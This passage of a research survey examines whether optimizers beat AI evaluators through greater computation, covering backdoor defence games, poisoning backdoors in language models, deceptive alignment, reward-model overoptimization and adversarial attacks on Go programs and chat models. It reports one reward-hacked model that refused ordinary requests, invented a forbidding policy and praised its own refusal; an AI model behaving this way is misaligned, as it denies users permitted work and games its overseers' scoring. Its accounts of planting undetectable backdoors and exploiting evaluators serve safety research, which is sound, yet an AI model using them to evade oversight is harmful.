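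The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it equals 1 when n is 65,536, so the bound gives no saving over trying every assignment. It falls to 1/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The actual algorithm needs much larger inputs before it saves anything. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the algorithm's own settings to work out when it stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The simpler version does so on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, and no computer could store an input large enough for either version to be faster than exhaustive search.

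The refutation therefore won't help anyone run inference on a real Bayesian network. But the treewidth bound and the sharper learning result of Blanc and colleagues each assumed some form of the hypothesis, so their proofs no longer establish anything. The hypothesis also supported the assumption about counting groups of mutual acquaintances that Dwork and colleagues used for tests that can query the predictor. That assumption may still be true, but there is now less reason to believe it. Dwork and colleagues' second proof doesn't need it.

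### Why P ≠ NP survived

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for an efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP efficiently. The post presents the second reason as more compelling. The October algorithm's speedup does not extend to all of NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into a formula adds too many variables. Extending the speedup to all of NP would require a far lower running time of 2^(n^o(1)).

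According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic proved in November that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a square table. Researchers had sought this result, known as VP ≠ VNP, for decades. To get the permanent, one multiplies together one entry from each row and column, then adds up the products over all ways of choosing the entries. Even for tables of zeros and ones, this is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and so is exact Bayesian inference. However, computers can do more than add and multiply, so the theorem doesn't show that inference is hard for them. Fortnow thinks a resolution of P versus NP is still far away.

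### Asymptotic and practical speedups

An asymptotic speedup slows the growth of running time as the problem gets larger, while a practical speedup reduces the time needed to solve problems of the sizes people face. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is asymptotic and has no practical effect. An attack from July is mainly a practical speedup, with little asymptotic effect.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme based on lattices, was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST for signatures that could withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice, after about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000 in computing costs. Using the symmetry reduces the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from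 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, the time falls from about 585 years to under five minutes. But the attack still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size restores the original security. The attack also doesn't apply to other lattice schemes.

The impossibility theorems allow the problem size to grow, so their proofs still work after a speedup like this if the keys are made larger. But a real evaluator faces problems of a fixed size. If an optimizer has an attack that takes 2³⁸ steps while the evaluator has only one that takes 2⁶⁴, the optimizer has a large advantage even if their computers are equally fast.

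### Structured and unstructured lattices

Much lattice cryptography relies on learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. In the unstructured version, the coefficients are independent random numbers. Structured versions generate each block of equations from a single random row, which makes keys smaller and encryption faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this pattern and treated both versions as equally hard.

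On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. For a fixed number of blocks, each of size n, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps. This quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but far slower than exponential. With n = 65,536, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2²⁵⁶, while 2ⁿ is 2^65,536. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concluded that cryptographers can no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers.

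The algorithm doesn't threaten the standards in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, explained why in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks for more security, and the number of steps the attack needs grows much faster with the number of blocks than with n. At n = 256, the formula n^(log₂ n) gives only 2⁶⁴ steps, but it leaves out enormous factors. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. It expects the attack to improve in the near future but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the operations needed at the sizes people use.

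The hardness assumption fared better for unstructured lattices. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on them, and no improved attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security, which seems right because the system that searched for these attacks has broken other schemes.

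Attacks using ordinary computers have also improved somewhat. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves certain unstructured versions of LWE in time 2 to the power of order n/ln ln n. The algorithm doesn't cover the case where the modulus and the errors both grow polynomially with n. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses Hu's algorithm to attack structured versions. Like Hu's algorithm, these attacks only start to help at astronomical sizes.

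A construction can also fail while its hardness assumption holds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (August 2026), Olejnik and Naskrecki used AI agents to break eight published constructions and traced each failure to something built on top of the assumption. In one common failure, a construction's random numbers did not follow the distribution its designers claimed. The same mistake could expose a white-box backdoor, which stays hidden only if the weights have almost exactly the right distribution.

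### Weaknesses that remain unpublished

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the cryptography in which they had found weaknesses. They said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

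The weaknesses have always existed, so anyone who knows the methods can work out things from public information that other people can't. The optimizer in the factoring bet is in the same position. Until the companies or someone else publishes the details, outsiders can't tell how far any assumption has weakened.

### How each result stands

The results that need no assumption are unaffected, because new algorithms can't overturn a proof. A fast algorithm outside the statistical query model could solve the hidden-directions task, but nobody has reported one. The worst-case results on Bayesian inference are also unaffected, since they need only P ≠ NP or a similar assumption about randomized algorithms. The bounds that needed the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer have proofs.

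The results that assume factoring is hard still hold, because no efficient factoring algorithm is publicly known. It is unclear from the December statement whether one of the secret weaknesses concerns factoring.

The assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn has not been broken. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a slightly subexponential algorithm for learning them in 2000, but cryptographers kept using the assumption because it only requires that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

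The lattice results are somewhat stronger than before. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues rely on unstructured problems, since their random matrices lack the repeating blocks that the quantum attack exploits. A backdoor based on structured lattices would now be harder to defend against an inspector with a large quantum computer.

None of these findings affects sparse principal components, but the evidence for that row was already weaker. It comes from the planted clique problem, which has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, so it can rule out polynomial-time inspectors but not quasi-polynomial ones. For example, in a random network of 1,000 people where half of all pairs know each other, groups of 20 mutual acquaintances almost never occur by chance, so checking all 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 would reveal a larger planted group.

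Obfuscation is the most exposed to a false assumption. The best-founded construction, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, relies on several, and its proof fails if any one is false. The assumptions include a version of noisy parities and a problem about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could solve.

### What it would take to end the argument

The general argument for computational asymmetry requires only that some one-way function exists. That assumption is enough for the results on posterior sampling, unlearnable robust classifiers and signature backdoors.

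Factoring, noisy parities and lattices each provide a candidate, as do ciphers and hash functions that rely on none of them. Breaking one candidate does not break the others. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, another entrant in NIST's standardization process, but did not weaken the case for lattices. Mythos Preview also attacked the widely used cipher AES. It made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but only for a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, and the attack still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

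Leonid Levin described a single function that is one-way if any function is, so using it doesn't require knowing which candidate is secure. It takes a short program and a string, runs the program on the string for a limited time, and outputs the program and the result. If some program computes a one-way function, a fixed fraction of inputs contain that program, and the corresponding outputs are hard to invert. A standard construction then combines many copies of the function to make almost all outputs hard to invert.

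Only a proof that no one-way function exists would end the general argument. P ≠ NP could still be true, in which case some problems would be hard, but nobody could efficiently generate hard problems together with their solutions, as someone who multiplies two primes appears to do. Efficient evaluators could then sample the posterior for typical data from any process they could simulate. Signature backdoors would stop working, and outsiders could find the planted collisions. But the evaluator would still make mistakes on rare inputs, and a stronger optimizer could search for those inputs.

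## Whether the constructed examples describe trained models

Even if all these hardness assumptions are true, the results that depend on them may not apply to the models people train. Cryptographers built the hard cases on purpose. Bubeck and colleagues hid the secret directions in their task, and in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar. The win-win theorem gives some reason to doubt that it does, because natural tasks of the kind it covers would yield cryptographic tools, and Degwekar and colleagues would find that very surprising.

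### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a kind of backdoor that changes a function's answer on one particular input, called the trigger. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, which can be infeasible. It only has to decide whether the input it has just received is the trigger. The game has four steps:

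1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class. The functions answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which. It can read the function's full description and draw more inputs.

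If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could pick any two functions that disagree on one input, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Suppose each function is a lock that opens for exactly one string of bits. An attacker who saw x\* first could make f the lock that opens for x\*, and f\* a lock that opens for some other random string. Whichever function the defender received, it would see a random lock and a string that almost certainly doesn't open it. Under the actual rules, f\* has to open for x\*, so a defender who receives f\* sees a lock and the one string that opens it, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

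### When the defender can win

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class. The defender's highest guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ(dε) is a quantity within constant factors of dε. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and can only guess if ε is too large compared with 1/d. Since the VC dimension also determines how many examples learning takes, Christiano and colleagues conclude that defence without computational limits is exactly as hard as learning.

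The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from those labels, and evaluates the new function on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses every input on which f and f\* differ. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs and errs at most about 1.5% of the time.

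This method can take exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defender can use that algorithm in the same way. The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is easy to defend but that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose.

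The more natural example is the decision tree, which asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches one of these deep leaves at most about 0.1% of the time. The defender raises an alarm whenever an input reaches one.

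To see why this catches the trigger, suppose x\* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f\*. Since f and f\* disagree on x\*, they also disagree on every input that matches x\* on the bits those two paths read, which is at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 20, and b must then be above 20.

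This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples, so it is much faster than any learning algorithm could be. But nobody has found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Looking inside a function is also not always this simple. Thomas Read found a backdoored logic formula in which every gate receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so a defender who checks gates one by one for unusual values will miss the trigger.

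Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size logic circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function from a secret key. After seeing x\*, it makes a "punctured" key that works everywhere except at x\*, hard-codes the wrong answer for x\* into the program, and obfuscates the result. To an efficient defender who has only the punctured key, the right and wrong answers at x\* look equally plausible, and the obfuscation hides the program's special treatment of x\*. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because f and f\* differ on a single input, which makes ε far smaller than 1/d.

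### Obfuscation without an obfuscator

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accept that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated program. They use the game, with training in place of the attacker, as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when there are signs that it is in training and badly when there are none.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* replies that a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people mostly can't work out how such networks reach their answers. This is true even of some small networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious effort to understand one with 432 failed.

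This is weak evidence for computational hardness. Some efficient algorithm may still be able to analyse a network that researchers can't explain, whereas the cryptographic theorem covers every efficient algorithm. The reply does show that trained networks can be hard to inspect even without a natural obfuscator.

The favourable results in the game may not carry over to trained models either. Relearning the function works because a random trigger is unlikely to be in the sample. In deceptive alignment, the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, and ARC expects that training a new model from scratch could reproduce the problem. A real defender can watch the whole training process, which is an advantage the game leaves out. Similarly, a defender who had the original key of the pseudorandom function could easily spot the trigger.

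### Backdoors that enter through labels

An attacker who can only supply training data is much more limited than one who can write the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers with a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. It defines poisoning as an attack in which this rule affects training only through the labels of the examples, and not through the training program, starting weights or random numbers. Most published backdoor attacks on language models fit this definition.

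The proof turns a poisoning attack into an algorithm for learning the trigger rule. The algorithm trains the model on examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger", as the attacker would, and then classifies a new input as a trigger if the backdoor fires on it. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the algorithm has an error of 5%. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. A secret key makes no difference, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

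Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce a fixed phrase in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers, using as many examples as the attacker.

In the main experiment, each input is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy version, only one number counts, and its position is secret. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random, and with long enough lists, learning the rule would be as hard as the learning with errors problem. The table also includes three attacks from earlier research. It gives accuracy with 10,000 triggers, and guessing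 would score 50%. The first two rows show the range over the four models, and the others show averages.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

For the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82–87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorized many of them without finding the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the cryptographic guarantee to apply, so some other efficient algorithm might learn this rule even though the experiment shows that fine-tuning can't.

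Kaneko also varied the rule's difficulty by requiring a trigger to contain between 1 and 10 particular strings. As the rule got harder, both attacker and defender needed more examples to reach 5% error. Their typical numbers were either equal or one step apart on a scale where each step roughly triples the number of examples.

### What the poisoning theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. The defender can't get these by reading the weights, and an attacker can make them rare or hard to recognise. Kaneko measured how many extra examples the defender needs when it has to look for likely triggers with an existing search method and label them by watching the backdoored model. For rules with one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. With three to eight strings it needed about three times as many, and with ten strings most runs failed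 even with 10,000 examples.

The theorem also does not cover backdoors that enter by other routes, such as direct changes to the weights, tampering with the random numbers, or training inputs optimized against the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues used the first two, and the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' work chooses the whole function. Their results are therefore compatible with Kaneko's.

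Ordinary training also shapes a model largely through examples, so the theorem makes it unlikely that a model will pick up an unlearnable rule just by fitting its data. But this covers only behaviour that the examples determine. On inputs unlike the training data, a model's answers also depend on its architecture and random starting weights, and a strong optimizer may well search among those inputs.

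### Hardness that nobody planted

Random numbers can make a network computationally hard to analyse even if its trainer is honest. A random compressing layer has colliding inputs whether or not anyone planted them, and no efficient algorithm can find them if lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this remarkable because cryptography normally takes careful design. Nearly all of it uses exact arithmetic in rigid structures, and small changes can destroy its security. A random compressing layer is a standard component that people use for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

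This is the best counterexample to the claim that only cryptographers produce hard cases, but its practical importance is less clear. The guarantee holds only if the first layer stays frozen during training, and most networks train that layer along with the rest. The collisions are also dangerous mainly when a trainer has planted one.

### Inputs that a trainer cannot produce

In his writing on worst-case performance, Paul Christiano makes a related argument that doesn't involve an attacker. Adversarial training corrects a model on the bad inputs that a second system, the adversary, finds, so it can't correct the model on inputs the adversary can't produce.

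*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* recounts his example of a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. This number is a 617-digit product of two primes, published as a challenge, and nobody has published its factors. An adversary could understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write down a bad input. But someone may publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy.

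The example is as artificial as the cryptographic ones, but the argument also applies to less exotic inputs, such as a future situation that an adversary can't write out in full detail. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that users may search for bad inputs with more resources than the trainer had. An adversarially trained evaluator is in this position when it faces a stronger optimizer.

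Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a bad input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The trainer then penalizes the model if it would behave badly on inputs that fit the description. His proposal requires that it still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably under every allowed description, and easy for the adversary to find a description that exposes bad behaviour, if there is one. The rules therefore have to exclude descriptions such as "an input that would make the model cause harm", which would count against any model. "Acceptable" is a low bar, since a model can make honest mistakes or do nothing useful and still meet it.

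The relaxation replaces a search problem with the problem of estimating how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can generate, and how likely such inputs are. For some conditions, nobody knows whether any input satisfies them.

ARC has tried to make these estimates from the structure of the network. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling. If the features tend to occur together, this estimate could be far too low. In ARC's early experiments, methods of this kind did no better than existing sampling methods.

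ARC has since found an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over networks with random weights. Training adds structure that can make such estimates wrong, and that structure could in principle be obfuscated in the finished network. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as it forms during training, but it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this.

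## Whether greater compute explains the failures seen in practice

Trained AI systems fail under optimization, and researchers have often recorded how much computation the optimizer and the evaluator each used. If these failures happen because the optimizer can compute more than the evaluator, they should be rare when the optimizer can compute less.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test because both players can see the whole board. The rules and the board determine the best move, so a program that misjudges a position lacks enough computation or a good method rather than information. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the program examines many possible continuations before each move.

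Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The first used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, by getting it to end the game too early. A hand-written rule blocked this strategy, so they trained another adversary with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans.

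The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

More lookahead helped KataGo only somewhat. The adversary examined only 600 positions per move, but it still won 82% of games when KataGo examined a million and 72% when KataGo examined ten million, more than 16,000 times as many as the adversary. Examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

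Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. A new adversary with 6% of the defended program's compute won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, using a different trick. Another ring-building adversary won 56% of games against a later version at 65,536 positions per move.
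2. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The last adversary had 26% of the defender's compute and won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary with under 5% won 81% at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096.
3. They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. A ring-building adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move.

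These results are strong evidence that an optimizer doesn't need more computation than the evaluator to exploit it. KataGo had to learn to judge every kind of position well, while the adversary only had to find one kind that KataGo misjudged. The adversary also trained against a frozen KataGo, which couldn't adapt to its attacks. Defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

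The ring attack also seems to result from a missing algorithm. Human novices can easily learn to defend against it, so correctly judging the positions it creates can't require much computation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions. KataGo could have generated as many of them as it needed from the rules, but its training didn't include a search for them. This doesn't mean an efficient program could have no weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is intractable.

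### How true reward rises and falls

When the evaluator is a reward model trained on human preferences, no fixed rules determine the right answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

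They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so for n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 and d is about 2.4. The gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

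where RL is reinforcement learning, and α and β depend on the proxy and the method. At first the gold score rises, but β eventually drags it down, while the proxy's score keeps rising. In the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it started. The corresponding peak for reinforcement learning is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

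Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak, even though they learned from the same number of comparisons. In the best-of-n formula, halving β while keeping α the same doubles the height of the peak. The advantage of larger proxies supports the view that the evaluator lacks computation, since a larger network takes more computation to train and run. But another test favours the data explanation. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons instead of once did not improve the gold score, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

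Gao and colleagues found that making the optimizer larger had little effect. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, and warned that the pattern might not hold once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

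According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that over-optimization persists across all the main ways of using preferences.

### A limit that computation cannot remove

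Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about any others, so nobody can use it to do better, on average, than picking the best of those 2M. If every answer suits every prompt and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain over an average answer is at most

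$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2M)\}}.$$

Without a tight limit on K, the ceiling is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The ceiling applies even to an evaluator with unlimited computation, but it depends on the assumption that comparisons carry no information about unseen answers. Real reward models generalise to unseen answers to some extent.

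The theory did well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the dataset grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), though ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Each proxy saw every comparison once, so larger datasets also took more computation to train on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

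### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much computation the evaluator used for each answer. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Smaller judges were trained to imitate its scores, some giving a score immediately and others reasoning first. Language models were then trained to get high scores from the smaller judges. The table shows how well four of the smaller judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement, and how the gold judge's scores for the trained language models changed.

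| Judge | Agreement | Gold score under optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ends low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's scoring guides | 89.7 | Ends low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Stays low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Climbs high |

Agreement on ordinary answers predicted results under optimization poorly, since the second and fourth judges were almost equally accurate on those answers but had different results. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones only delayed the decline and raised the peak. Longer reasoning helped, but the successful judges had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so they had more information as well as more computation.

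The success was also partly illusory. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one high-scoring model and found that it refused ordinary requests, made up a policy that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The model also beat a Gemini model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. It had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the model, so the optimizer didn't have a large advantage in hardware either.

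### Scaling the defence of image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how an image classifier's robustness improves with scale. They trained classifiers with N parameters on D synthetic images, using attacked versions of the images, and fitted the remaining loss with

$$\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

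Larger models reduce the first term of the formula, and more images reduce the second. The third, E, depends on the quality of the images but not on their number or the size of the model. The study's best classifier correctly labeled 74% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The previous record was 71%. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%. People also score about 90% on these images, because the attack alters roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fits.

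Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best classifier. They concluded that progress requires better algorithms and network designs, which fits the missing-algorithm explanation. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had also found that larger models did not bring proportionate gains. But Bartoldson and colleagues kept the attacker's computation fixed when fitting their formula, so the formula can't show whether the ratio of the attacker's computation to the classifier's matters.

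### Varying both sides in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) varied the attacker and the model under attack separately. It mainly studied language models trained to classify text, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Size alone did not reliably protect a model. One attack fooled the smallest film-review classifier almost every time and one with about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

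Adversarial training worked better, but attackers could keep up with a smaller proportional increase in compute. Suppose that, for a model of a given size, the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate grows as the defender's training compute raised to the power s. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 for every size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Attacking larger models took more compute relative to defending them, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

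The attacks used very little computation in absolute terms. Before adversarial training, an attack on a spam classifier could succeed half the time with a millionth of the computation used in the model's original training. After a small amount of adversarial training, attacks using the same amount of computation succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the computation needed to make chat models comply with harmful requests half the time. Going from a target model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied the computation by 20 for a compute-intensive search, but by only 2.8 for a method that needs little compute. Much of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running the target model, since the larger one is 14 times the size and the search has to run it repeatedly.

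### More time to think

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that evaluators are short of computation. The OpenAI study varied how much computation the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini used before answering. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore an adversary's passage meant to change the answer. On many tasks, the adversary's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks succeeded more often when the adversary had a longer passage or more attempts, but longer reasoning could offset this. The models had no special training against the attacks, and their weights stayed the same, so extra data can't explain the improvement.

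There were exceptions. In some cases, attacks initially succeeded more often as the model reasoned longer, perhaps because it needed some computation to follow the adversary's instructions. Longer reasoning also didn't reliably stop harmful requests when the rules were ambiguous, because the adversary could find a wording that didn't clearly break them.

Images were another exception. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that attacks on a version of o1 with vision succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. In their own experiments, extra computation greatly helped models whose training had made them somewhat robust, but did little for the others. One 20-billion-parameter model gained little from longer reasoning until they retrained its image-processing component on attacked images. Their explanation is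 that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if it can't first make sense of the altered image.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust. But when the adversary could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The effect of extra computation therefore depends on what the optimizer can observe, as well as on how much computation each side has.

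### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would fix the data and vary each side's computation independently. The task should be small enough that researchers can calculate the exact posterior mean s(a) of every option. They could then measure the approximation error q(A) − s(A) at the option A that the optimizer chooses, since averaging over random options could hide that error.

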